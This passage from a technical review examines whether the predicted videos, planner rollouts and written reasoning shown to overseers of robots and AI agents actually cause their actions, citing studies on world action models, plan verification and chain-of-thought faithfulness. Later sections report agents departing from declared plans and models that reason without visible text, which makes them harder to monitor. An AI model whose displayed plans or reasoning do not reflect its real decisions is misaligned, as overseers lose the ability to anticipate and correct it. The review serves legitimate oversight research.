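Here τ² is the variance of the true values and σ² is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, a plan that scored 2 points above average gets a forecast of 1 point above average. If the plans are equally good, τ² is zero and every forecast becomes m, which is correct. When σ² is the same for all plans, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the robot acts as before and only the displayed forecast changes. But the results for MuZero suggest that unfamiliar plans have larger errors. Their scores need more shrinkage, which can change which plan the robot chooses. Without the extra shrinkage, the planner tends to favour unfamiliar plans, because their scores have the largest errors, both high and low, and the planner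 picks the plan with the highest score.

This calculation applies to planners that score whole plans and take the best. Monte Carlo tree search relies on averages and visit counts, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The winning rollout doesn't show how many alternatives it beat. A display could state that number, because overseers should be more sceptical of a rollout chosen from a hundred candidates than of one chosen from two.

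### Compounding error and the planning horizon

To produce a long rollout, a model uses each prediction as the input for the next. Suppose each step adds an error of at most δ and multiplies the error already present by at most a factor g. After k steps, the error can reach

δ · (1 + g + g² + … + gᵏ⁻¹)

With δ = 1 cm and g = 1, the error is 20 cm after 20 steps. With g = 1.2, it is 7 cm after 5 steps, 26 cm after 10 and 187 cm after 20. With g = 0.8, it never exceeds 5 cm. A block sliding into a bowl behaves like the last case because the bowl brings slightly different paths together, whereas small differences grow for a ball on a ridge. The early frames of a rollout are therefore usually more reliable than the final frame, even though the final frame shows whether the task succeeds.

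*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured how far ahead latent world models remain useful. These models predict numerical features of future images instead of the images themselves. The test used successful demonstrations from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. At points along each demonstration, the model predicted the effects of the expert's next five steps and of 100 random alternatives. The researchers ranked the action sequences by how close the predicted states came to a later observation in the same demonstration. They counted the model as reliable if the expert's actions ranked above at least 90% of the alternatives on average.

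With five-step rollouts, the models were reliable only for targets five to ten steps ahead, while the expert took 16 to 53 steps to complete a task. Training the predictor on its own outputs should reduce compounding error, and extending this training from one step to five raised one model's range from five steps to ten. Neither extending it to 20 steps nor using a predictor 81 times larger brought any further gain.

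Compounding error was not the main obstacle. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, every prediction was exact, but success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. The planner chose the rollout that came closest to a target it could not reach in five steps. This rule can reject a necessary detour, such as moving the gripper into position before a grasp. The chosen rollout would then be accurate in every frame and would be the real reason for the action, but an overseer would see the arm approach the target and have no hint that the planner had rejected the detour it needed.

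Rollouts that extended to the target made the ranking reliable again at 20 steps, the longest distance in that test, despite the accumulated error. Alrasheed and colleagues also let the models control the arm for whole tasks:

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Five-step rollouts, no observations after the first | 23% |
| Five-step rollouts, new observation after every step | 30% |
| Thirty-step rollouts, new observations, same computing cost | 47% |
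| Five-step rollouts, new observations, subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

The subgoals came from an expert's demonstration, which a deployed robot wouldn't normally have. When a planner uses subgoals, an overseer needs to see them, because a five-step rollout makes sense only if you know what target the planner was trying to reach.

### Predicted images as explanations

Other world models produce images, which people can inspect without training. Wenninghoff proposed using them to explain an agent's behaviour to developers in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (2024). The prototype uses DreamerV3, an agent that learns its policy from a world model's predictions. When a user asks about an action, the prototype starts from a past step. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and this repeats until the model predicts that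 the agent has reached its goal. The images are blurry and measure 64 by 64 pixels. If the agent travels in a circle, the predicted surroundings are different when it gets back to where it started. The sequence is generated after the action, so it can't have caused the action, although it comes from the agent's own policy and world model. Wenninghoff had planned a user study but not yet run it.

A world action model is a robot policy that predicts future video together with actions, so the video exists before the robot moves. *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov et al., 2026) compared such videos with what happened next. Its policy controls two-armed robots in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with 50 tasks such as stacking blocks. The researchers trained the policy on 50 demonstrations per task in clean scenes, then tested it in similar scenes and in randomized, out-of-distribution scenes with new backgrounds,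 clutter, lighting and table heights. Each time the robot finished a group of actions and was about to plan again, they compared the predicted camera image with the real one.

In successful runs in the familiar scenes, the predictions were good, with a squared pixel error typically about a ninth of that from repeating the last camera image. Success there stayed between 86% and 96%, except in the 6% of runs with the largest prediction errors. In randomized scenes, success fell from 85% in the runs with the most accurate predictions to 27% in those with the least accurate, and a third of all runs were in this worst group. Failure might have caused some of the large errors, for instance when a dropped object left the robot in a strange situation. But the pattern also appeared when only predictions from the first 100 steps were counted, and runs with accurate early predictions succeeded twice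 as often as runs with poor ones. An unfamiliar background could still have made the video and the actions worse separately.

Sidorov and colleagues then reviewed 20 randomly drawn failures from each setting. In familiar scenes, the video had correctly predicted 19 of the 20, including the outcome. It showed the gripper failing to release a block, blocks stacked in the wrong order, or an object dropped beside its target. The policy generates video and actions together, and no component rejects a video that shows the task going wrong. In randomized scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from misperceiving the changed scene. In those 13, either the video departed from what happened, or the robot grasped a distractor object and the video showed it doing so. With only 20 failures sampled, the true share of misperception failures in randomized scenes could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

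In familiar scenes, then, an overseer who knows the task could see the wrong stacking order in the video and stop the robot. The video covers only the next group of actions, so the warning would come shortly before the mistake, and the robot would have to wait for approval. The overseer could also see in the video that the robot is reaching for a distractor. But when the predicted scene differs from the real one, the video may show a perfect placement that never happens. The overseer can discover this only by comparing earlier predictions with later camera images, and the result for the first 100 steps suggests that this comparison is worth making.

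*EVO-WAM* (2026) includes an example of a generated video that would wrongly reassure a viewer. The task was to put a blue stapler on a scale, and the video shows the stapler on the weighing platform at step 120 of 194. When the researchers ran the accompanying actions in a simulator from the same starting scene, the gripper moved towards the scale but left the stapler on the table.

Developers also use world models to test a policy before deployment, by letting it act inside the generated video. Someone who gives a robot standing permission might rely on such tests. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) compared seven world models with conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot. In one RoboTwin task, where the robot arranges blocks by size, a policy failed in 66% of runs while grasping the small block and in 16% while placing it. In one world model, these figures were 6% and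 46%, so engineers relying on it would try to improve placing when grasping was the larger problem.

The models were also poor at predicting when a small change would make a policy fail. Zhang and colleagues selected 60 pairs of nearly identical RoboTwin scenes with sharply different policy success rates. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated the difference. For example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points. Repeating the tests in the original simulator reproduced the differences almost exactly, so chance explains little of the gap. An overseer who tested the policy on the changed scene in any of these models would probably have approved it for that scene.

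### Checking plans by their predicted outcome

A program can judge the prediction before the robot moves, so that a person doesn't have to. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) describes such a system for a small robot arm that moves coloured blocks. GPT-4o, a model that handles images and text, proposes three plans. A latent world model predicts the result of each step, and a learned critic checks whether consecutive predicted states fit together and whether the last one satisfies the instruction. If no plan passes, GPT-4o revises its proposals up to twice. If none passes after that, the robot carries out a plan without approval. In one example, the arm was told to put the red block to the left of the blue one. The critic rejected the first plan because the world model didn't predict that the red block would end up there, and the robot used the second. The predicted outcome affected the action,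 so "the first plan would have left the block in the wrong place" is a causally faithful explanation, whether or not the prediction was right.

The full system succeeded in 50 of 60 trials (83.3%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for GPT-4o alone. All ten of the full system's failures came from slips in grasping or placing. Avoiding incorrect plans can explain only a small part of the improvement, because GPT-4o alone chose an incorrect plan in just four trials. Its other 24 failures came from slips in execution. Both systems used the same movement skills, so chance or plans that were easier to execute may explain much of the rest.

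A critic's verdicts are only as reliable as the predictions it judges. When an earlier world model replaced the new one, the critic had not approved 38% of the plans that the robot carried out. Its approval was also a poor predictor of success. 67% of the unapproved plans succeeded, compared with 59% of the approved ones. Eze and Crick also had the systems rank possible plans for 42 real scenes. Using the raw camera image, the new model put a correct plan first in 71.4% of scenes, and the earlier model in 23.8%. Replacing the camera image with a rendering in the style of the training data raised these figures to 97.6% and 71.4%. In a harder simulated task with nuts scattered among clutter, only 61.8% of the plans that the full system's critic accepted succeeded. A "verified" label on an overseer's screen would therefore have been much more reliable in some of these settings than in others.

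### Comparing predictions with reality during execution

Once the robot starts moving, its camera provides evidence that earlier checks can't use. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the video that a world action model predicted with new camera images as the robot works. A simple image comparison isn't enough, because a harmless shadow can change many pixels while a slightly loose grip changes only a few. Their verifier, a small neural network, therefore also receives the remaining actions and the instruction. It returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and the robot replans if this drops below 0.5.

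The researchers tested the verifier on matched runs in which the robot continued regardless of the verifier's output. These runs failed 77.8% of the time when the verifier had called for a new plan and 31.6% of the time when it had not. On five hard tasks in randomized scenes, removing the predicted images from the verifier's input reduced the robot's success rate from 76.4% to 71.6%, a larger drop than removing any other input caused. Across six tasks on a real robot, the robot succeeded 75% of the time with the verifier and 61.7% of the time when it always executed 64 actions before replanning.

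*Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (Qin, Tan and Wang, 2026) also uses the predicted images for recovery. If the robot should be holding a bottle but isn't, a language model compares the predicted image with the camera image and gives an instruction such as "pick up the orange juice bottle". On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm, the detector gave a failed run a higher alarm score than a successful one 99.2% of the time. With its threshold set to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs, it caught 97.1% of failures, compared with 67.6% for a plain pixel comparison. Each run's score is the highest alarm score at any point in the run, so some alarms may have come too late to help. Recovery raised the success rate only from 97.85% to 98.10%, and from 72.60% to 72.98% on a harder version of the tasks.

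Even this detector's alarms would be mostly false if failures are rare. The robot fails in 2.15% of LIBERO runs, so 1,000 runs would include about 21 failures, and the detector would catch nearly all of them. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 49 of the other 979 runs, so roughly 70% of its alarms would be false. False alarms hardly matter if they only make the robot plan again, but a person who has to respond to each alarm may start to ignore them.

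Some verifiers compare events with a prediction other than the agent's own. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes CheckVLA, which uses a separately trained world model that stays fixed while the robot works. Such a check can show that an action went wrong, but it doesn't test the accuracy of the agent's own rollout, which is what an overseer would have seen.

Checks on single actions can also miss the failure of a whole step in the task. *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026) gives the example of a drawer that opens exactly as predicted but gets pushed shut before the robot brings the bowl. Its system therefore also specifies in advance what should be true after each subgoal. It sets one range of measurements that counts as success and another that indicates the most likely failure. The system then classifies a new observation as pass, fail or unknown, and can repeat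 the check later, for instance just before the robot lowers the bowl into the drawer.

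## Whether the predicted future causes the action

A predicted video can match everything that happens afterwards even if it played no part in the choice, as with the medicine robot's display. Comparing predictions with camera images can't reveal whether the prediction influenced the action. To test that, researchers have to change the prediction, keep the agent as it is, and see whether the action changes in the way the new prediction implies.

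### What a fair test holds fixed

Most world action models produce an action by denoising, starting from random numbers and refining them in steps, often ten. Two runs on the same camera image can therefore produce different movements. A fair test changes only the predicted future and keeps the network's weights, the image, the instruction and the starting random numbers the same.

The edited prediction should also show a specific new action. Suppose a red cup and a blue cup stand on a table, and the robot's predicted video shows it lifting the red one. An engineer replaces this with an equally realistic video in which it lifts the blue one. If the robot then lifts the blue cup, the video determined the choice, and if it still lifts the red cup, something else did. If the gripper closes on empty air, we learn only that the prediction affects the movement somehow. Networks often malfunction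 on inputs unlike those in training, so a failure isn't evidence that the robot was following the video.

Over many scenes, the engineer could count how often the robot lifts the cup shown in the substituted video and subtract how often it lifts that cup without the substitution. If it lifts the blue cup in 90 of 100 scenes with the substituted video and in 5 of 100 without it, the substitution raises the rate by 85 percentage points. Experiments on world action models tend to use cruder measures, such as how far the movement shifts or how often the task fails.

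### Three ways to connect prediction and action

We know that a minimax planner's predictions cause its action, because its program uses known arithmetic to compute the choice from the predicted states. In a neural network, the wiring determines only which parts can affect others, so predictions could be connected to the action without influencing it.

| Design | What the wiring guarantees | What it leaves open |
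|---|---|---|
| Video first: the policy generates a video, then computes actions from it | The prediction comes before the action and can affect it | Whether the action follows the video, since the policy usually sees the camera image too |
| Joint: the policy denoises video and actions together | The unfinished video can affect the unfinished action | Whether the two end up agreeing |
| Display only: the action never reads the prediction | Editing the prediction can't change the action | Whether the prediction is accurate |

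An action model can receive a predicted video without following it exactly. In *Say, Dream, and Act* (2026), the action model receives both the generated frames and real camera images, and it uses the video as an example so that it can correct spatial errors in the generated frames. As a result, a viewer can't tell from the video which parts the robot will follow.

Generating the video and the actions together doesn't guarantee that they agree either. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) compared a policy's predicted video with a separate world model's prediction of what the policy's actions would do, using 100 pairs at each of four points in training. The share of the policy's videos that showed the task completed rose from 18% to 50%, while the share of the world model's predictions that did so stayed between 6% and 13%. The world model may have underestimated how often the actions would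 succeed, but its predictions didn't improve along with the videos.

In the policy that *Forward Dynamics Models* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents, the part that predicts the future receives the features from which the policy computes its action, but the action part never receives the prediction. Learning to predict still raised success on five real-robot tasks, from 83% to 96% in one version of the policy and from 66% to 83% in another. The robot normally runs without generating the predicted video. If its designers turned the video on for an overseer, it would show the predicted result of the action. That prediction might be accurate, but it could not be the reason the policy chose the action.

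Separating the predicted future from the action can even improve performance. In *PonderPounce-WM*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to summarise a robot's history for an action network and also to predict how the camera image would change. On 16 simulated tasks that require memory, this raised success from 60.8% to 67.4% when the action network received only the summary, compared with 64.0% when it also received the predictions. The summary-only policy kept most of its gain when the team removed the predictions at run time.

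### Fast-WAM, iWAM and what retraining can show

Generating video is slow, so researchers have asked whether robots need it. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes four separately trained versions of one policy. The Fast-WAM version learns to predict video during training but computes its actions without future frames, and it doesn't generate them when it runs.

| Version | RoboTwin success | LIBERO success |
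|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM: video training, no prediction at run time | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions generated jointly | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training, no prediction | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Dropping the prediction at run time made little difference, but dropping the video training lowered scores by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. When a real robot folded towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM takes 190 milliseconds to compute a group of actions, compared with 810 for the video-first version. Yuan and colleagues suggest that video prediction may be valuable mainly for what the network learns from it in training.

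However, the test scenes resembled the training scenes. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in unfamiliar scenes. They trained a Fast-WAM policy and a video-first policy on DROID, a large dataset of real-robot demonstrations, and tested both on tasks absent from the training data. In simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials and the video-first policy in 96.7%. On a real robot, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. When the real-robot task was to put three blocks in a bowl, Fast-WAM placed at least one block in 80% of trials but never all three, while the video-first policy placed all three in 85%. Fast-WAM also sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction.

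On LIBERO the difference was much smaller. With the training method that suited Fast-WAM better, the two policies succeeded in 97.6% and 98.5% of familiar trials, and in 51.3% and 54.4% of trials where the team altered the objects, positions, instructions or tasks. Predicting a future therefore seems to help most when the training data are diverse and the scene is new.

Kapoor and colleagues then built iWAM, which gets most of this benefit without generating a video. A single pass through the video network produces features that correspond to one possible future, and the action network uses those features. iWAM succeeds nearly as often as the video-first policy in simulation, and it is about six times as fast. An overseer would have no video to watch, because the future that guides the arm is represented only by features inside the network.

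The Fast-WAM results don't show that world action models ignore the videos they generate. Suppose engineers train a second hospital robot that picks a corridor from its camera image alone, and it reaches the ward just as quickly. Its success would show that the hospital can do without the simulation, but the original robot would still have turned right because it predicted a cart.

*Z-sight* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both situations. Its policy generates actions together with visual tokens, which are numerical features of the coming camera images. On the hardest level of SIMPLE, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, the policy succeeded 73.1% of the time. A version trained without the prediction did nearly as well, succeeding 68.3% of the time. But when the team cut the connection from prediction to action in the original policy, its success rate fell to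 7.5%.

The results for unfamiliar scenes show that a policy with predictions does better than one without, but not which parts of the prediction affect the movement or whether a viewer would notice those parts. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*. Access to the predicted future raised success by about 15% in altered scenes and lowered it by 2% to 4% in familiar ones. They add that comparing separately trained policies can't establish whether the prediction affects the action at run time.

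### Switching the prediction off

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-WAM*, avoided retraining by teaching a single network to act both with and without access to its predicted video. For the same image and starting noise, the prediction's effect is then simply the difference Δa between the two actions. Its usefulness is the resulting reduction in squared error relative to a human demonstration:

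usefulness = (2 · r · Δa − Δa²) / D

where r is the correction that the action without prediction needed, and D is the number of values in the action. Take a single movement, so that D = 1. The demonstrator moved the gripper 10 mm, and the policy without prediction would move it 8 mm, so r = 2. If the prediction adds 1 mm, the squared error falls from 4 to 1, a usefulness of 3. If it adds 5 mm, the error rises to 9, and the usefulness is −5. The prediction influenced the action more when it did harm. Causal faithfulness depends on whether the prediction changed the action, and a harmful change counts as much as a helpful one.

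Averages can hide such effects. Access to the prediction changed the network's average success by only +0.8 points on LIBERO and −0.8 on RoboTwin. On 26 of RoboTwin's 50 tasks, success changed by at most one point, but it fell by 54 points when the robot had to press a stapler and by 34 when it had to place a can in a basket. The other 48 tasks gained about one point each on average, so these two account for more than the whole decline. They were also among the three tasks that prediction hurt most in both Fast-WAM versions that make predictions.

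This evidence is useful to an engineer because it suggests that when the stapler task fails, the predicted future is a likely cause and correcting its influence should help. Zhang and colleagues did this by training a small additional network that adjusts the prediction's effect on the action, which reduced the losses to 6 and 14 points. Switching the prediction off still can't show whether the robot was pursuing what the video depicted. It also misses cases where the robot takes a different path from the one in the video and still succeeds.

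### Replacing the prediction

Ye and colleagues tried several replacements in their fixed policy. At every denoising step, the policy receives a number indicating how noisy the prediction still is, and they could set this number independently of the prediction's content.

| What the action network received | SIMPLE, hardest level | RoboTwin, familiar scenes | RoboTwin, randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
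| The policy's own prediction | 73.1% | 82.4% | 40.1% |
| Noise, labelled as noise | 61.7% | 79.0% | 33.9% |
| Noise, labelled as a normal prediction | 16.7% | 50.5% | 15.3% |
| A prediction from another episode | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| A copy of the present scene | 5.8% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Nothing (connection cut) | 7.5% | 5.8% | 1.8% |

When the label correctly marked the input as noise, the policy fell back on the current camera image and did almost as well as before, but it usually failed on SIMPLE when the label presented the same noise as a normal prediction. The most informative replacement is a prediction from another episode, because it has the statistics of a real prediction and differs only in what it predicts. This replacement ruined performance, so the policy depends on the content of the prediction.

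But the team counted only success at the original task. A robot that faithfully pursued the other episode's future would fail at that task, and so would one that moved aimlessly, as the equally bad results with the connection cut suggest. To test the direction of the effect, Ye and colleagues took 11,676 recorded moments from real-robot tasks and replaced the prediction with features of what came next in the recording. The policy's actions moved closer to the demonstrator's, reducing the squared error by 11.9%. A faithful prediction should produce this kind of change, although the effect is modest. The tokens are also not pictures, and a decoder that turned them into pictures could add details that the policy never used, as with MuZero's hidden states.

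Other policies reacted much less to damaged predictions. Tang and colleagues mixed noise into the predicted future at up to half strength, and the actions changed by less than 1%, with no substantial effect on success. When they swapped the two predicted time slots, so that the later state came first, the actions changed by 2.3% to 2.4% in familiar scenes and success fell by 6% to 11%. In altered scenes, the actions changed by 13% to 14% and success fell by 24% to 32%. They conclude that such policies mainly use the temporal order of the predicted future and tolerate errors in its exact content.

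If that is right, a person watching the video may be focusing on details the policy barely uses, such as which object the gripper holds and where it ends up. The policy may be using little more than the direction of change. Half-strength noise is a weak test of this, though, because it blurs the prediction without contradicting it, and the network may still recover the main content. Reversing the order of the prediction or substituting one from another episode gives the policy a clear but false prediction, and both changes seriously hurt performance. Replacing one cup with another in the prediction would show whether the identity of the object matters.

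Ma and colleagues also found small effects when they added noise to the unfinished video of a joint policy. At full strength, the noise raised the policy's action error by 4.4% on LIBERO, 5.5% on RoboTwin and between 0.2% and 1.2% on five real tasks. They added the noise only once, partway through denoising, so the remaining steps could repair some of the damage. They measured error as the distance to the demonstrated action, and that distance can stay the same when the action changes.

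The answer may even change during a single task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) perturbed the near, middle and distant parts of a joint policy's predicted future in five tasks on a real robot. Perturbing the middle and distant parts did more harm while the arm was searching for an object or approaching it, whereas the near part mattered more during grasping, placing and handing over. The last frame of a predicted video, which shows the finished task, could therefore help cause the approach but have little effect on how the fingers close.

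### The same test on written reasoning

Researchers had already run such tests on text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a language model's reasoning short, or inserted an error into it, and checked whether the answer changed. Mendi and Bent recall in *Why2Speak* (2026) that models could reach the same answer despite these changes. Those 2023 models are long out of date, but later studies have kept both methods and encountered problems with each.

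In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) used a program to reverse the logic of the first reasoning step of a question-answering agent built on GPT-4o. The agent then rewrote the remaining steps, and a second language model scored the new answer's similarity to the original. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of mathematics questions. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, but the final answer still scored 0.97 out of 1 for similarity.

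Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "theater", but the design doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it, and in those cases the answer may well have depended on the written correction. The experiment would have to keep the later steps fixed as well to rule that out. The sample size is also unclear. The setup describes 500 questions, but the overall rate of 77% comes from 30 reasoning traces, and the three category rates would require at least 40. The difference between mathematics and the other subjects is still plausible, because a model can recall a well-known fact without working it out, but usually needs the intermediate results of a long calculation.

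*Why2Speak* tests whether an assistant following a group conversation can decide at each point to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right at about 13% of these points, for instance when the group has accepted a wrong fact. The main model, Qwen3-8B, can run with or without written reasoning on the same weights. With reasoning, the rate at which it interrupted when it should have been silent fell from 98.9% to 23.2%, but it now also missed 57.9% of the occasions to speak.

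Many decisions changed when Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning short, but even more changed when they replaced the missing part with neutral filler of the same length. Disturbing the usual format was enough to push the model back towards speaking all the time, so the changes alone don't show that the content of the reasoning matters. The effect of the content appears only when the edits are compared, because keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did. Mendi and Bent describe this effect as modest but statistically reliable. Robot experiments need the same control. A policy that fails without its prediction may simply be missing an input it always had in training, so replacing the prediction with a realistic substitute is a better test than cutting the connection.

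They also tried to train the model to depend on its reasoning, by raising the reward for a correct decision by 30% whenever the second part of the reasoning had changed that decision. Dependence did not increase. The reward was the same whether the model used the content or merely needed some text in that place. Another version, trained to decide without any reasoning, missed only 7.9% of the occasions when it should have spoken, with a similar rate of false interruptions. A developer who cares only about performance would therefore choose this version, which gives an overseer no reasoning to read, much as a developer who needs speed would choose Fast-WAM over a policy that generates video.

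For driving, the available evidence suggests that written reasoning has little effect on the action. When the models that Song and colleagues tested were given contradictory decisions, such as continuing instead of braking, their planned trajectories hardly changed. If the text had determined the trajectory, the car would have driven into danger, so those models evidently relied mostly on other inputs.

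Newer language models also need less written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. As with Fast-WAM, a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning may still use that reasoning when it does. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the steps must contribute to the solution, but this reason for trusting written reasoning applies to fewer problems as models become more capable.

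### Which displayed plans have earned the claim

Rollouts have the strongest claim to causal faithfulness when they are the full record of a planner's search or the predicted results that led a critic to reject a plan, as in *Verify2Act*. In both cases, the predictions determine the decision through code that people can read.

The evidence for predicted video supports a weaker claim. In several policies the predicted future affects the action, and the policy in *Z-sight* depends on it heavily. But no one has proven that the robot acts for the reason a viewer would see in the video, such as to pick up a particular object or put it in a particular place. A developer who wants to claim this for a particular policy should replace the predicted video with realistic videos that call for different actions, and report how often the robot takes those actions. The claim can't hold for a display-only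 design, however accurate the video is, because the video doesn't affect the action.

The claim that written reasoning causes the action needs separate evidence for each task. That evidence is reasonable for calculations, modest for the decision to speak or stay silent, and poor for well-known facts and for the driving models.

Even a policy that passes may not use its prediction every time. The finished version of *Utility-WAM* estimates whether a video is likely to help before generating one, and skips the video for 75.5% of its decisions on RoboTwin. An overseer's display would have to mark those decisions, because a video generated for them afterwards would look just like the ones that guided the arm.

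## Whether agents carry out the plans they show

An agent may choose its first action because of a rollout and later depart from that rollout, as the hospital robot did when it replanned halfway down the right corridor and took a lift. In other agents, the component that picks the movements may not use the plan at all. Overseers need to know how long an agent is likely to follow a plan they approve and, if it departs from the plan, whether it had a good reason.

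### Why the later steps are less certain

Most planners search again after every action or every few actions. The new search can produce a different plan even if nothing unexpected has happened. In the hospital robot's displayed path, 70 simulations supported the turn, 30 supported the step just after it, and perhaps only two or three supported the fifth action. Once the robot has turned, it can run 100 new simulations to decide what to do next, and it may well choose another route.

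New observations can also lead a robot to change its plan. If it has a 5% chance of doing so at each step, the displayed plan has a 77% chance of remaining unchanged after five steps and a 36% chance after twenty. Forbidding replanning would make the display more reliable, but the robot would perform worse. In *When to Trust Imagination*, a real robot succeeded more often when it could drop a plan that no longer matched its camera image. A better remedy is to mark on the display which actions the agent has committed to and which it will reconsider. For a world action model, the committed part is usually the next group of actions.

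### Predicting five moves in Sokoban

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much an agent's plan reveals about its next few actions. They trained four types of agent on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. They then trained a separate neural network to predict each agent's next five actions from the board and the action the agent had just chosen. A prediction counted only if all five actions were right. Another version of the predictor also received a record of the agent's internal computation.

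| Agent | How it chooses moves | What the predictor also received | Help in predicting actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search with a learned world model | The most visited rollout | Large |
| Thinker | Learns for itself which futures to simulate | All rollouts and a summary of the tree | Large |
| DRC | A network with memory, no world model, some signs of planning | Activations inside the network | Moderate |
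| IMPALA | A network that doesn't plan | Activations inside the network | Moderate |

When trained on 50,000 recorded moves, the predictor correctly predicted all five of MuZero's next actions 40% of the time without the plan and 87% of the time with it. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, this would correspond to 83% and 97% accuracy per action. Adding MuZero's second and third most visited rollouts did not improve the predictions.

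Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and had the predictor forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. Plans improved these predictions too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't. The blue square had no effect on the score, so training didn't push those two networks to represent it. The rollouts did include it, because the team had trained the world model to reproduce the whole board. Designers who want a rollout to show a hazard that doesn't affect the agent's reward would have to train the world model to predict that hazard.

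A trained network read these plans, and a person might do much worse. The network had up to 50,000 examples of how one agent behaves, so it could learn to correct for plans that the agent regularly abandons. If MuZero always did the opposite of its rollout, the network could still predict it perfectly, while a person who believed the rollout would be wrong every time. The 87% figure therefore isn't the share of rollouts that MuZero carried out. The set-up also made prediction easier in two ways. The agents always took their most probable action instead of drawing one at random, and the team had replaced MuZero's usual world model, whose hidden states nobody can read, with one that predicts the board.

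For DRC and IMPALA, the team tried a second method. They trained a world model alongside each agent, let the finished agent act inside it for five steps, and gave the predictor the resulting simulation. When the world model was accurate, this worked even better than using MuZero's and Thinker's own plans to predict those two agents, because the simulated agent saw almost the same boards as the real one and so made almost the same moves. Neither DRC nor IMPALA used the simulation to choose its actions, so such a simulation can match behaviour very closely without any causal faithfulness. An overseer who only wants to know where an agent will go next might reasonably prefer it to the agent's own plan.

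However, action predictions from outside simulation generally lost more accuracy than those from plans when the team degraded the world model. The team did this in three ways: making the model much smaller, having the game ignore a quarter of the agent's moves, or drawing the player's figure up to one square away from its true position. Inside a faulty simulation, the agent sees boards unlike any in its training and may behave strangely. A planner's rollout can contain faulty boards too, but the planner bases its real choice on that same rollout. For predictions about the blue square, neither method was consistently more robust, because these predictions require an accurate picture of the board as well as the agent's intentions. All these results come from one game, and those for the degraded models come from a single trained copy of each agent.

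### Revising a plan or failing to follow it

In an agent built on a language model, the plan is often just text near the start of a long record, and nothing forces the agent to follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks done through text commands. The agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the bin. Its plan had two branches, one for a tomato in the fridge and one for a tomato on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took a tomato there, a sensible switch to the second branch. It heated the tomato but then kept opening, closing and using the microwave. The record ends after 20 actions, and the agent never went to the bin.

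Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, score these two kinds of departure separately. One language model checks whether the agent carried out each step of its current plan, including any revised plan. Another judges the quality of the plan and, if the agent revised it, whether the new version deals with whatever prompted the change. An agent that replans well can therefore score highly on both. This only works if the agent records its revisions, because otherwise someone reading the log cannot easily tell a revision from a lapse. Two of the three agent systems in the study left no explicit plan in their logs, so Jia and colleagues could not check whether those agents had followed one.

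The largest study of such departures covers plans that developers write for their agents. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software. Its standard instructions list four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The team rated each run by the geometric mean of three scores: the share of planned phases that occur, the share that occur in the right order, and a score that falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

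| What the agent did | Phases present | Order | No additions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test before finding the code, then patched and validated | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Found the code, patched it and stopped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Followed the plan and also ran the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

Running the existing tests is good practice, but it lowers the agent's overall score almost as much as starting in the wrong order does. The score therefore can't be used to tell whether a departure from the plan was wise.

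GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs, where the bug report was likely to include the fault's location, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Its failed runs were slightly more compliant than its successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. For two of the other three models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs were clearly more compliant than failed ones.

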